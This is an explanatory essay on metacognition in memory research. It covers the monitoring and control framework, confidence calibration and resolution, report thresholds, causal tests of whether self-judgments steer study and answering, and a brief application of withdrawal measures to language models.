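# Must self-evaluation regulate behaviour to count as metacognition? Monitoring and control in people, animals and AI systems

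## Monitoring and control in memory research

Metacognition is the assessment and regulation of one's own thinking. A student revising for a French vocabulary exam does both. She reads *échelle*, "ladder", covers the English, recalls it, and decides that she knows it. She keeps forgetting the next word, *écureuil*, "squirrel", so she puts the first card aside and goes back to the second. Her judgment of her own memory has changed what she does next. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how much that change matters. If she had made the same judgment but studied the cards in the order they lay, would that still be metacognition? The same question arises for monkeys that decline difficult trials and AI systems that attach a probability to their answers.

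Most memory researchers describe the student in terms from Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990). Reading, rehearsing and retrieving words belong to the *object level*, the processing that does the task. The *meta level* is the processing that receives information about the object level and can change it. *Monitoring* is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and *control* is the flow back, which starts, continues, changes or stops object-level processing. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening to a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

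The line between the levels is not sharp, because the same kind of operation can occur at either one, as Koriat points out in *Metacognition and Consciousness*. Recalling "ladder" is the task itself in the exam, but it is a way of monitoring when the student covers the English to check herself. So the levels are better understood as roles an operation can play than as places in the brain.

### Three principles, and what they exclude

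Nelson and Narens's framework rests on three principles. First, cognitive processes divide into an object level and a meta level. Second, the meta level contains a dynamic model of the object level, such as a mental simulation of it. Third, information travels in opposite directions in monitoring and control. Nelson and Narens took the word "meta" from Hilbert's metamathematics and Carnap's metalanguage, a language for talking about another language. As in those cases, the meta level is about the object level and not the reverse, as when a student has a view about her French vocabulary.

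The second principle is the least obvious of the three. Why should control need a model? Nelson and Narens cite a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control systems, which Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, proved. Their setting has a system in some state *s*, a regulator that takes some action *r*, and an outcome *z* that the two jointly determine. They call regulation successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measure by the entropy

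H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

a quantity that is zero when the outcome is always the same.

Suppose a regulator sometimes does *r*₁ and sometimes *r*₂ in the same state of the system, and these lead to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy of the outcomes by shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one, so it is not optimal. An optimal regulator's actions in a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without loss. This leaves a function *h* from states of the system to actions of the regulator. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's states as mapped by *h*.

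This is a much weaker sense of "model" than a mental simulation. Suppose each French word is either learned or not, one more round of study always fixes an unlearned word, and the student can stop or continue on each. If she stops on the learned words and continues on the others, every word ends up learned and the entropy is zero. The same happens if she goes over every word regardless. That policy is a constant function, so it satisfies the theorem while using no information about her memory. It wastes time, but the theorem doesn't take time into account. Conant and Ashby also say that a regulator can be equally successful without being a model, but is then more complex than it needs to be. People may well hold a running model of their own memory, but that claim needs evidence from people, which the theorem doesn't provide.

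Nelson and Narens contrast their own arrangement with three that it excludes. The first is a mechanism without any feedback. A student who spends two minutes on every word, whether or not she has learned it, would be an example. They call the second "spylike" because it has information about the system but no control over it, like a time traveller who may not affect history. The student would be in that position if a tutor turned the cards and she knew which words she hadn't learned but could do nothing about it. In the third, the relation is symmetric, and their example is two department chairmen discussing their respective departments. Each learns about the other's department, but neither is at a meta level with regard to the other.

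This list and Nelson and Narens's diagram leave open whether the spy lacks metacognition or merely lacks a use for it. Nelson and Narens also write that monitoring is logically independent of control, even if not always psychologically, because control by itself provides no information.

### Four judgments and the decisions they inform

In experiments, monitoring is usually a judgment that a person reports, and control is observable behaviour, such as how long the person studies a word. Researchers classify the judgments mainly by when people make them and what they are about.

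| Judgment | When the student makes it | What she estimates | Decision it should inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of learning | Before studying a word | How hard it will be to learn | How much time to plan for it, and which method to use |
| Judgment of learning | During or after study | Whether she will succeed on it in a later test | Whether to stop studying it |
| Feeling of knowing | After failing to recall an answer | Whether she knows it all the same | Whether to go on searching, or to relearn it |
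| Confidence | After producing an answer | The probability that it is correct | Whether to give the answer or withhold it |

Nelson and Narens suppose that the student decides whether to keep studying by comparing her judgment with a standard. She first sets a "norm of study", the degree of mastery she thinks she will need for the exam, plus an allowance for what she expects to forget before then. She then studies a word and judges how well she knows it. If her judgment falls short of the norm, she gives the word more time, perhaps with a different method, and judges again. When it reaches the norm, she moves on.

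Memory search works similarly. People first get a quick feeling of knowing, as when a quiz contestant presses the buzzer before she has the answer in mind. If the search then finds nothing, they consider whether the answer is worth more effort and whether they still feel that they know it. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, found that the stronger people's feeling of knowing, the longer they searched before giving up without an answer. When people gave a wrong answer instead, their feeling of knowing was unrelated to how long they had taken.

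Once she has an answer, she needs a *threshold*, the level of confidence at which she will give it rather than withhold it. Memory researchers call this the report criterion, and it can change while memory does not. In experiments that Nelson and Narens review, marijuana made people give more wrong answers and high altitude on Mount Everest made them give fewer, but neither changed the number of right answers. A person's answers therefore depend on at least two things, what she can retrieve and how confident she must be before she answers, and a test score alone cannot separate them.

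All of this assumes that the judgment helps cause behaviour. Koriat writes that metacognition researchers assume that subjective feelings such as the feeling of knowing "actually exert a causal role" in behaviour. But the finding about search times is a correlation, and Nelson and Narens present the arrows in their diagrams as hypotheses about causes.

Ease-of-learning judgments, judgments of learning and feelings of knowing correlate only weakly with one another, which suggests that they reflect different aspects of memory. Timing also affects how accurate the judgments are. If the student judges *écureuil* a second after reading it, the word is still in short-term memory and seems well learned. Nelson and Narens suspected that a short delay would force her to consult long-term memory, which the exam will test. Dunlosky (1994) reported two experiments in which delayed judgments of learning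 predicted later recall better than immediate ones in every condition, whether people had learned by rote or with mental images, and whether they had seen the items once or repeatedly.

### Resolution and calibration

Confidence judgments can be accurate in two ways, and the difference matters when people act on them. *Resolution* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration* is how closely the level of confidence matches the rate of success.

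Suppose the student answers ten practice questions. She is 90% confident in five of them and gets four right. She is 60% confident in the other five and gets one right. Her average confidence is 75% and her score is 50%, so her calibration is poor; she is overconfident. Her resolution is good. Each of her five right answers can be paired with each of her five wrong ones, which makes 25 pairs. In 16 of them the right answer had the higher confidence, in 1 the wrong answer did, and in 8 the two were tied. The measure that Nelson and Narens prefer is Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which leaves out the ties:

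G = (16 − 1) / (16 + 1) ≈ 0.88,

where +1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

A classmate who says "50%" to all ten questions and also gets five right has perfect calibration but no resolution, because he is equally confident in his right and wrong answers. If the exam takes off marks for errors, the first student can withhold every answer she rated below 70% and hand in five, four of them right. The classmate can't benefit from a threshold, because any threshold would keep all ten of his answers or none. But if each student stops revising once they expect to score 70%, her judgment will mislead her and his will not. The kind of accuracy a person needs therefore depends on what the judgment is used to regulate. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, whose terms these are, considered resolution more fundamental than calibration, and memory research has largely followed them.

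Judgments can also be consistent without being accurate. In Nelson and Narens's first experiment on the feeling of knowing, in 1976, people ranked the items consistently, including on retests, but the rankings barely predicted which items they would later recognise. Nelson and Narens began comparing people's view of their own memories to the image in a fun-house mirror. They eventually concluded that a single presentation had not registered the items in long-term memory well enough to leave much to monitor. In a later experiment, 63% of the people who saw each item once and took the test immediately had a positive gamma, which was not reliably better than chance. The figure was 86% among people who first studied each item until they recalled it correctly once and took the test three weeks later.

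### Where the framework came from

The work on control is older than the work on monitoring. Behaviourists, who dominated American psychology in 1960, studied stimuli and responses and had little interest in what happened between them. Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960), in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, proposed that behaviour consists of feedback units called TOTEs (test, operate, test, exit). The person compares the present state with the desired one, acts to reduce the difference, compares again, and stops when no difference is left. The student with her cards does this when she tests herself on a word, studies it, tests herself again, and puts the card aside.

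Laboratory research on monitoring began with Hart (1965), *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*. Hart asked people general-knowledge questions. When they could not recall an answer, they judged whether they would recognise it among several alternatives, and then took the recognition test. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, the judgments were relatively accurate. Hart thought this ability was useful because, if an internal monitor signals that an item is not in memory, the system "will not continue to expend useless effort and time at retrieval" (quoted in Koriat).

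Hart thought the monitor had direct access to what is stored in memory. Koriat (1995) argued instead that the feeling of knowing reflects how much partial information comes to mind, whether or not it is right. Someone who thinks of "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia may feel strongly that she knows the answer. Koriat sorted questions by how readily they brought answers to mind and by how often those answers were correct. The feeling of knowing predicted recognition when the answers that came to mind were mostly correct, but the relation vanished or reversed when they were mostly wrong. This somewhat weakens Hart's claim of direct access but does little to undermine his view of what the feeling is for, since a person can use an unreliable signal to guide behaviour as readily as a reliable one.

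The developmental psychologist John Flavell coined the word "metacognition" in the 1970s while studying what children know about their own memories. In 1979 he defined it as "knowledge and cognition of cognitive phenomena". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this definition and the feedback loops of 1960 reflect conflicting ideas of metacognition, the first as knowledge about one's own mind and the second as regulation of it. Nelson and Narens's framework accommodates both but leaves open whether a system with only one of them qualifies.

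### Why ask for control at all

If knowledge, or something like it, were enough for metacognition, many devices would qualify. A satellite navigation receiver reports its position with an estimate of its error, a spam filter assigns each message a probability, and statistical software prints a standard error beside each figure. These estimates concern the device's own output, and some are very well calibrated. If producing them were sufficient, the word "metacognition" would not distinguish these devices from a student, a monkey or an AI system that reports how sure it is. One proposal is therefore to require control as well, meaning roughly that the estimate must change what the system does next. Control cannot be the whole criterion either, because feedback loops are as common as error estimates. A person keeping her balance constantly corrects herself using information about her own state,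 and critics of the feedback view, including the philosopher Jennifer Nagel, have objected that it would make standing upright a metacognitive achievement. Defenders reply, according to the encyclopedia, that metacognition assesses the quality of cognitive activities such as remembering, categorising or solving a problem, and that its feelings, unlike the body's balancing reflexes, are conscious.

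## What it means for self-evaluation to regulate behaviour

The definition "changes what the system does next" is too loose to decide hard cases. A student who doubts an answer might search her memory again, cross the answer out, or hand it in and worry about it. Her doubt has some effect each time, but it plainly regulates her thinking only when she searches again. Memory researchers have no standard list of conditions for regulation, but four things that they measure or argue about can occur separately.

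| Test | What has to be true | A student who fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Informative signal | Some state of the system tracks how well its own processing is going, beyond what the stimulus alone shows | He rates a question as hard only because the textbook marks it with a star |
| Causal use | Changing that signal alone changes the next action | She knows which words she hasn't learned but studies the cards in the order they lie |
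| Effect on processing | The action alters study, search or effort, and does not only accept or reject a finished answer | She crosses out doubtful answers and never thinks about them again |
| Responsiveness to stakes | The policy shifts when costs and goals change | He leaves out every answer he is less than 70% sure of, whether or not errors lose marks |

### Informative signal

Suppose a teacher has never met a student but has a table showing what fraction of past pupils got each question right. The table will predict the student's results fairly well, but only from how hard the questions are. The student's confidence is evidence about her own memory only if it improves on the table's predictions. For example, she might be sure of the French for "squirrel", which most pupils get wrong, because she once had a French picture book about a squirrel.

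Let *S* be the question, *M* the student's confidence and *Y* whether her answer is right (1 if it is). The signal is informative if, for at least some questions and levels of confidence,

P(*Y* = 1 | *M* = *m*, *S* = *s*) ≠ P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*).

In words, someone who already knows the question can predict her success better by also knowing how sure she is.

The signal can pass this test and still mislead. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition*, ease of processing information often goes with correct recall, but in hurried reasoning it creates an illusion of correctness. The signal is also different from the number a person reports. Nelson and Narens describe someone who thinks of two plausible answers and feels strongly about both. If the experimenter accepts only one answer, that person may report low confidence in it because the other could be right.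 Some signals may never be reported. Koriat notes that the memory researcher Lynne Reder has argued that people choose many of their strategies without conscious deliberation. *M* therefore stands for the internal state, which a confidence rating measures imperfectly.

### Causal use

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories on which one thing causes another if changing the first would be a way of changing the second. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward base their versions of this idea on *interventions*. An intervention is a change made to one variable from outside that affects other things only through that variable. Pearl writes do(*M* = *m*) for an intervention that sets *M* to the value *m*.

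Let *A* be the action, such as giving an answer, and let *B* be everything else that bears on it and that *M* does not itself affect: the question, what the student knows, what she stands to gain. Coupling between the signal and the action exists if, for some action *a*, some circumstances *b* and two levels of the signal *m* and *m*′,

P(*A* = *a* | do(*M* = *m*), *B* = *b*) ≠ P(*A* = *a* | do(*M* = *m*′), *B* = *b*).

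Self-evaluation regulates a person's behaviour if an intervention that changes only how sure she is, while the question, her knowledge and the stakes stay the same, also changes the probability of her next action. Giving her a hint would not be such an intervention, because it would give her a better answer as well as raise her confidence.

A correlation between confidence and action is much weaker evidence. Nelson and Narens report that people spend longer studying the words they expect to be hard. The expectation could be the cause, but the words themselves could also produce both the judgment and the extra study time. *Écureuil*, for example, looks difficult and takes anyone longer to read and pronounce. If the word itself produces both, persuading the student that it was easy would not shorten her study time.

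An exam shows how far the two can diverge. It has ten easy questions followed by ten hard ones. The student is sure of the easy ones and unsure of the hard ones. She works through the paper in order, writes something for every question she reaches, and runs out of time after the twelfth. She has answered 100% of the questions she was sure about and 20% of those she was unsure about. If someone could make her sure of everything, she would still answer twelve of the twenty, and the same goes for making her unsure of everything:

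P(answers | do(sure)) = P(answers | do(unsure)) = 0.6.

The correlation is strong and the coupling is zero.

Comparing questions of equal difficulty can solve this problem, but not always, because difficulty differs from person to person. An answer that comes to mind easily may make the student feel sure, and she may also write it down before assessing it. Past pupils' results would not reveal this. Psychologists have therefore run experiments that raise or lower confidence without changing memory.

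### Separating the signal from its use

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, devised a procedure for measuring most of these quantities. In their model, a person thinks of her best candidate answer, assesses the probability that it is right, and gives the answer if that probability reaches her threshold. Three things can then vary separately: the resolution of her probabilities, also called *monitoring effectiveness*; how closely her decisions to answer follow those probabilities, called *control sensitivity*; and where she sets the threshold.

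Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students at the University of Haifa 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. About half the students had to recall the answers, and the rest chose from five alternatives. They first had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate the probability that each answer was correct. They then retook the test and could leave questions blank. Students in a moderate-incentive group won one shekel for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, on a random sample of 15 questions. In a high-incentive group, a wrong answer cost ten shekels and every answer counted. No student had to pay for losses with their own money.

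Because everyone had answered every question in the first pass, Koriat and Goldsmith could see which answers people withheld in the second and how confident they had been in each. Only 1.1% of answers changed between passes. Among students who recalled their answers, the gamma correlation averaged 0.87 between confidence and correctness and 0.97 between confidence and the decision to answer. For multiple choice, the figures were 0.68 and 0.93. So people followed their confidence more closely than its accuracy justified, presumably because they had no better basis for deciding. A single confidence threshold for each person, applied to the first-pass ratings, accounted for 92% of the decisions.

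The penalties changed the threshold, which averaged 0.61 in the moderate group and 0.84 in the high-incentive group. A well-calibrated person would maximise winnings with thresholds of 0.50 and 0.91 respectively. The method gives an upper bound on each person's true threshold, so the moderate group may not really have been too cautious, but the high-incentive group probably was too bold. After adjusting for a difference between the groups on the first pass, 88.7% of the answers that the high-incentive students gave were right, against 81.4% in the moderate group. But the high-incentive students got only 39.1% of all the questions right, against 44.6% in the moderate group.

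The more cautious people already are about which answers they give, the more right answers they lose for each further gain in accuracy. In one of Koriat and Goldsmith's simulations, a perfectly calibrated person's answers fall evenly across eleven levels of confidence, from 0% to 100%. If she must answer everything, she gets 50 of every 100 questions right. If she gives only answers in which she is at least 50% confident, three quarters of them are right, and she still gets about 41 right. Raising that threshold to 90% increases her accuracy to 95% but leaves her with only about 17 right answers. The first step gains 25 points of accuracy and loses 9 right answers, while the second gains 20 points and loses 24.

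Koriat and Goldsmith assigned students to the incentives at random, so the experiment is good evidence that stakes change what people report. It is weaker evidence that people use their confidence to decide what to report, because the experiment did not manipulate confidence. The 0.97 is a correlation between students' confidence ratings on one pass and their decisions on the next.

Their second experiment narrows the alternatives. Thirty students answered a mixture of questions, some of them "deceptive", such as what the capital of Australia is, which many people confidently believe is Sydney.

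| | Standard questions | Deceptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma, confidence and correctness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Gamma, confidence and decision to answer | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Estimated threshold | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Questions answered correctly when answering was compulsory | 27.9% | 11.8% |
| Questions answered correctly when blanks were allowed | 22.3% | 7.6% |
| Accuracy of the answers given when blanks were allowed | 75.0% | 21.0% |

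The students treated the two kinds of question almost alike, though their confidence was almost useless on the deceptive ones. A right answer earned as much as a wrong answer cost, so at 21% accuracy they were losing money. The deceptive questions were also harder, but that doesn't explain the result. When Koriat and Goldsmith mixed standard questions with very difficult ones, accuracy was 11.2% when participants had to answer every question, but being allowed to leave blanks still raised it to 63.0%.

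The decision to answer followed confidence even where confidence did not match accuracy, so knowing the right answer can't explain both, though the speed with which "Sydney" comes to mind still could. The procedure may also affect what it measures, since having to rate every answer may make people choosier. On the deceptive questions, students who took the compulsory test first, with its ratings, went on to use a threshold of 0.79, while those who took it second had used 0.47.

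Koriat and Goldsmith thought that signal-detection theory, the usual tool for separating sensitivity from threshold, does not work properly for tests that let people leave answers blank. *No Special K!* (2007) defends a version of the theory in which people judging their own answers are trying to detect whether those answers are right. The paper draws on two experiments with questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, including one in which the penalty for an error was either 0.25 or 4 points. This version also gives separate figures for sensitivity and threshold. The disagreement is mostly about how to calculate these figures, and has little bearing on whether sensitivity and threshold can vary independently.

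### A measure of selective withdrawal

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, adapts the procedure to language models. After each answer, the model chooses whether to keep it or withdraw it. Cacioli's main measure is the difference between two withdrawal rates:

Δ = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right).

Suppose Ana answers 20 questions and gets 12 right and 8 wrong. She then withdraws 6 of the wrong answers and 3 of the right ones. Her withdrawal rates are 6/8 = 0.75 for wrong answers and 3/12 = 0.25 for right ones, so Δ = 0.50. Of her 11 remaining answers, 9 are right, which raises her accuracy from 60% to 82%. Ben gives the same 20 answers with the same confidence in each, but withdraws none. His Δ is 0 and his accuracy stays at 60%. Δ therefore depends on how people use their confidence as well as on how well it tracks whether their answers are right. Someone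 who withdrew all 20 answers would also score 0 (1 − 1), so indiscriminate caution does not raise Δ.

A high Δ does not show that confidence influenced behaviour, though. Ana may have crossed out nine chemistry answers because her teacher told her that chemistry was her weak subject. Her Δ would still be 0.50, but her confidence in the particular answers would not have affected which ones she crossed out.

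A Δ of zero is just as hard to interpret, because Ben may have good reason to keep every answer. If there is no penalty for errors, he scores 12 and Ana scores 9. If each error loses a mark, Ana leads by 7 to 4. If each error loses ten marks, Ana scores −11 and Ben −68, and both should have handed in very little. To find out whether Ben's confidence affects his behaviour, an examiner would have to raise the penalty and see whether he drops his doubtful answers.

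The same difficulty applies to a language model that keeps every answer. Cacioli describes that pattern as consistent with monitoring without control, but it is equally consistent with a model that has no useful signal to act on. The two are easy to tell apart in Ben's case because we know his confidence. Cacioli also scores the task separately from the choice to keep or withdraw, so keeping every answer doesn't lower a model's task score. He acknowledges that the choice may reflect response style as much as monitoring.

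### Output filtering and process regulation

When Ana crosses out the exam answers she has little confidence in, her paper improves, but she knows no more than before and has thought no harder about any question. This is *output filtering*, the use of confidence only to accept or reject a finished answer. *Process regulation* is the use of confidence to change the processing itself, such as what she studies, how long she searches for an answer and how much effort she spends. *Metacognitive aspects of memory* (2007) describes students doing both in one exam. They divide their time between the questions, which is process regulation, and they score themselves before handing in the paper, which by itself only helps them decide which answers to strike out.

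Koriat and Goldsmith model only how people filter the answers they retrieve. They conclude that people can't readily improve what they retrieve but can improve what they report. *Controlled Processes in Voluntary Remembering* (Koriat, Goldsmith and Halamish, 2008) also covers control of the search itself. Before retrieval, a person decides whether to search, chooses a strategy and thinks up cues, such as where she was when she learned a word. After retrieval, she may refine the strategy and the cues. So regulation can come after an answer has come to mind, provided that it leads to more or different processing.

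Some forms of control fall between the two. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extend the model to the choice of how precise an answer to give. A student who is unsure of a date can write "the 1860s" instead of "1867". She has changed the answer rather than just accepting or rejecting it, but she may not have searched her memory any further.

Nelson and Narens describe another mixed case. Someone thinks of an answer, finds that her confidence is below her threshold, and keeps searching. When she finds nothing better, she lowers the threshold and gives the original answer. Her comparison between confidence and threshold may be exactly the one Ana made with her pen, but Ana stopped after the comparison, whereas this person goes on to search.

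The hardest case is declining a question altogether, which matters because many experiments let animals do this. Nelson and Narens count stopping an action as control, so declining may qualify under their definition. A student who reads a question, judges that she won't know the answer and moves on avoids searching her memory for it. People can make such judgments because the quick feeling of knowing that precedes recall is fairly accurate.

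If stopping anything at all counts as regulation, then a spam filter regulates its processing whenever it blocks a message, and the test excludes very little. On a narrower reading, a judgment regulates processing only if the processing would have been different without it. A student who skips an exam question before searching her memory does less remembering than she otherwise would, so her judgment has regulated her processing. If she searches, finds an answer and leaves the space blank, she has done the same remembering and changed only what she writes. Both cases leave the same blank on the exam paper, but timing can help to distinguish them, because a student who gives up after one second has probably not searched for long, whereas one who gives up after a minute probably has.

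## Does monitoring drive control, or control drive monitoring?

The student with the flashcards seems to give *écureuil* more time because she feels that she doesn't know it. But perhaps she finds out how hard the word is by studying it. After ten seconds on the card, she notices how long it is taking and concludes that she will probably forget it. Long study goes with low confidence either way, so a correlation between the two can't show which came first.

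Koriat, Ma'ayan and Nussinson (2006), in *The Intricate Relationships Between Monitoring and Control in Metacognition*, compare this question to a puzzle about emotion. The common-sense view is that we run from a bear because we are frightened. William James argued in 1884 that we are frightened because we run. Fear and running occur together on both views, but the views differ on how running faster should affect fear. If fear drives the running, a person who runs faster should be less afraid afterwards, because she has done more to escape. If she infers her fear from her running, she should be more afraid the faster she runs.

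On the *judgment-first* account, which most memory researchers assume, a student monitors how well she knows a word and studies it until she is satisfied. Extra study should therefore leave her more confident. On the *effort-first* account, she studies the word for as long as it takes to learn and treats that effort as a sign of difficulty, so longer study should leave her less confident.

Koriat and colleagues think that each account is right about a different kind of effort. Effort is *goal-driven* when a person chooses to try harder, for example because a word is worth extra marks. It is *data-driven* when it depends on the item itself, as when an odd spelling takes longer to memorise. They predict that judgments rise with goal-driven effort and fall with data-driven effort.

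### Reading difficulty off effort

In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Haifa studied 60 pairs of Hebrew words, taking as long as they liked over each. After each pair they estimated their chance of recalling the second word when shown the first. The estimates averaged 67.6% for pairs studied for less than the student's median time and 43.9% for the rest. The relation between study time and estimate was negative for all 20 students. About four months later, the students recalled 10.9% of the quickly studied pairs and 3.9% of the slowly studied ones, so the estimates were at least in the right order.

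Koriat (2008) challenges the adage "easy come, easy go" and argues that people remember easily learned items better. Koriat and colleagues cite Bahrick and Phelps, who tested people on Spanish words eight years after they had learned them. People recalled about 14% of the words they had needed to see only once or twice, and about 2% of those that had taken eleven or more presentations. The extra study does not itself harm recall. When Koriat and Ma'ayan (2005) set the study times themselves, both recall and judgments of learning increased with study time. Longer study predicts poorer recall only when people study a word longer because it is difficult.

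The second experiment tested the idea that people study each item until it reaches a "norm of study". Twenty students studied word pairs at their own pace, and each had a partner who saw every pair for that student's average study time. The self-paced students spent 7.0 seconds on difficult pairs and 3.8 on easy ones. If they were trying to bring every pair up to one standard, the gap in recall between easy and difficult pairs should have been smaller for them than for their partners. It was about the same, and so was the gap in judgments. Despite the extra study time, the self-paced students expected, correctly, to forget more of the difficult pairs.

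This is strong evidence against a fixed norm of study, but weaker evidence against judgment-first accounts in general, because a student could judge her progress as she studies and stop when she is no longer making any. She would then spend longer on hard words and still end up less sure of them. Kornell and Bjork (2007) similarly argue that people study difficult items for longer because learning slows down sooner on easy ones, so people move on from those sooner. Koriat and colleagues suggest that learners might track their effort and stop when it is no longer rising. Something would still have to monitor the studying in order to end it. Under the effort-first account, that monitoring is just not the judgment people report afterwards.

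Here too, study time and judgment could have a common cause, the word's apparent difficulty. Koriat and colleagues had asked 19 other people to rate the pairs for difficulty, and when they held those ratings constant, a correlation of −0.24 remained between study time and judgment. But the ratings can't reflect what makes a pair hard for one particular student. In the fourth experiment, 20 students went through the list four times, and each had a partner who saw every pair for as long as the student had chosen. The gamma correlation between study time and judgments averaged −0.60 for the students who chose the times and −0.36 for their partners. So the choosers' times reflected something personal, which could be the effort they felt or a private sense of difficulty that came first.

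Experiments that manipulate effort are better evidence that effort affects judgments. Koriat and colleagues describe one in which people recalled either 6 or 12 examples of their own assertive behaviour. Those who recalled 12 rated themselves as less assertive, presumably because finding so many was hard. Kelley and Lindsay (1993) used priming to make answers come to mind faster, and people became more confident in them.

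Students can also base these judgments on a better cue than study effort. In the third experiment, 34 students made some judgments immediately and others after they had studied a block of 20 pairs. With the delay, the gap in judgments between pairs studied briefly and pairs studied for longer fell from 18.4 points to 10.0. The gamma correlation between judgments and recall rose from 0.44 to 0.79, in line with Dunlosky's finding that delayed judgments are more accurate. Koriat and colleagues think that students relied more on how easily they could retrieve the word when they judged after a delay.

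### Trying harder on purpose

The fifth experiment combined both kinds of effort in one task. Sixteen students studied the word pairs three times, with a test after each round. Half the pairs were worth one point if recalled and half were worth three, and the value appeared on the screen just before each pair. The seventh experiment had the same structure but used reasoning problems and confidence ratings. Forty-six students chose the symbol that completed a pattern, for one point or five, and then rated the probability that they were right.

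| | Word pairs | Reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|
| Points for a correct answer | 1 or 3 | 1 or 5 |
| Average time at low and high stakes | 3.5 s and 4.2 s | 34.8 s and 38.7 s |
| Average judgment at low and high stakes | 63.0% and 66.9% | 67.0% and 69.9% |
| Correct at low and high stakes | 68.8% and 68.7% | 40.7% and 43.1% |
| Change in judgment per extra second, between stakes | +5.3 points | +0.7 points |
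| Change in judgment per extra second, at the same stakes | −7.0 to −8.2 points | about −0.5 points |

(The changes per second for word pairs come from the first round.)

Higher stakes made people spend more time and feel more sure. Among items with the same stakes, people felt less sure of the ones that had taken longer. The slopes for word pairs can be combined into a rough formula. Let *d* be the seconds that a pair takes because it is difficult and *g* the seconds that a student adds because of the stakes. Her study time is *d* + *g*, and her judgment is approximately

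J = J₀ − 7.5*d* + 5*g*.

Suppose a learner spends five seconds on each of two pairs. The first takes five seconds because it is hard, while the second takes four because of its difficulty and one more because it is worth three points. The formula puts her judgment of the second pair 12.5 points higher, so study time alone can't determine the judgment. Koriat and colleagues infer that people attribute part of their effort to the item and part to their own choice, but do not know how people do this.

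A simpler explanation of the positive slope is that seeing "3 points" on the screen made students more optimistic. Their extra study did not improve recall, and the extra time on reasoning problems did not reliably improve accuracy, so the higher judgments did not reflect better performance. Varying the stakes while holding study time fixed would separate the two explanations, but the experiment didn't do that. The effect of stakes on study time is also hard to produce. Earlier attempts to change study time with incentives had limited success, and Koriat and colleagues added a practice task to make sure students took the points into account.

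The confidence results also show that effort can be a misleading cue. On one of the two types of problem, students did no better than chance, with 24.5% correct out of four options, yet their confidence averaged 68.2%. They were still more confident in their quicker answers, although speed was almost unrelated to accuracy on these problems.

In the sixth experiment, the relation between effort and judgment reversed even at constant stakes. Koriat and colleagues told 48 students that they had 15 minutes for 40 sets of six words and probably wouldn't reach the end. Some sets had a common theme and others were unrelated words. The students now spent longer on the easier sets. In the group for whom every set was worth the same, judgments averaged 26.6% for sets studied briefly and 49.9% for sets studied longer. This suggests that the students used a quick first impression to decide whether a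 set was worth the time, as the judgment-first account requires. A pilot study with the original word pairs did not produce this reversal. People under time pressure still spent longer on the difficult pairs, perhaps because abandoning something that takes only a few seconds isn't worth the trouble.

Koriat and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions about cause and effect rest mainly on correlations. They manipulated stakes, delay and time pressure and looked at how each changed the relation between effort and judgment, but they did not manipulate the judgment itself.

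### Changing the judgment

An experimenter can change a person's judgment about a memory without changing the memory, because some things affect only the judgment. Rhodes and Castel note in *Metacognitive illusions for auditory information* that the appearance of printed words can strongly influence people's predictions of their recall, even when it has no relation to what they later recall.

*Framing effects on metacognitive monitoring and control* (Finn, 2008) varied only the wording of a question. After studying a word pair, some people judged how likely they were to remember it and others how likely they were to forget it. These are logically the same judgment, but people asked about remembering were more confident and chose fewer pairs to study again, although both groups had learned equally well.

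Another method uses people's memory of how they did on an earlier test. Finn and Metcalfe gave people more practice on some pairs in the first round and less in the second, and did the opposite with other pairs. By the end, people could recall both kinds equally well, but their second-round judgments still followed their results on the first test. Metcalfe and Finn (2008) used a similar design in *Evidence That Judgments of Learning Are Causally Related to Study Choice* to see which pairs people would restudy. People followed their mistaken judgments, choosing more of the pairs they wrongly thought they knew less well.

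Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018), in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, ran a similar experiment on perception, in which people judged the average colour of a group of shapes. In one condition, the colours varied a lot but had a clear average. In the other, they were alike but their average was close to the boundary between the two possible answers. The researchers balanced the conditions so that people were right about equally often in each. People were less confident when the colours varied more, and in that condition they more often asked for further information before deciding.

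Each of these manipulations may have affected choices by a route other than confidence. Asking about forgetting may prompt people to restudy however confident they feel. Someone who failed a word on the first test may choose it again because she remembers failing, without consulting her present judgment. Varied colours might themselves make another look seem worthwhile. But each objection applies to a different manipulation, and in all three cases choices shifted in line with confidence. The simplest explanation of all three results is that judgments directly influence choices, and these results support it considerably better than the correlations in Koriat and Goldsmith's exam experiments did.

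This is compatible with the effort-first results because the experiments measured different decisions. Koriat and colleagues mostly measured how long people stayed with the item in front of them, while Finn, and Metcalfe and Finn, measured which items people chose to return to. Kornell and Bjork suggest that people choose what to study deliberately, but that persisting with an item is self-perpetuating, so people may choose easy items yet persist longest on hard ones. A judgment could easily govern which items people choose without governing how long they persist.

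### Judgments nobody asked for

Another weakness of most of these experiments is that they ask for a judgment after every item, which may change what people do. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) reviews the evidence. In one series of five experiments, students who made judgments of learning recalled fewer unrelated word pairs than students who made none, but only when the list also contained related pairs and students set their own pace. The proposed explanation is that judging each pair made students notice which were easy and concentrate on those. If so, the judgments did change how students controlled their study, but only because an experimenter had asked for them.

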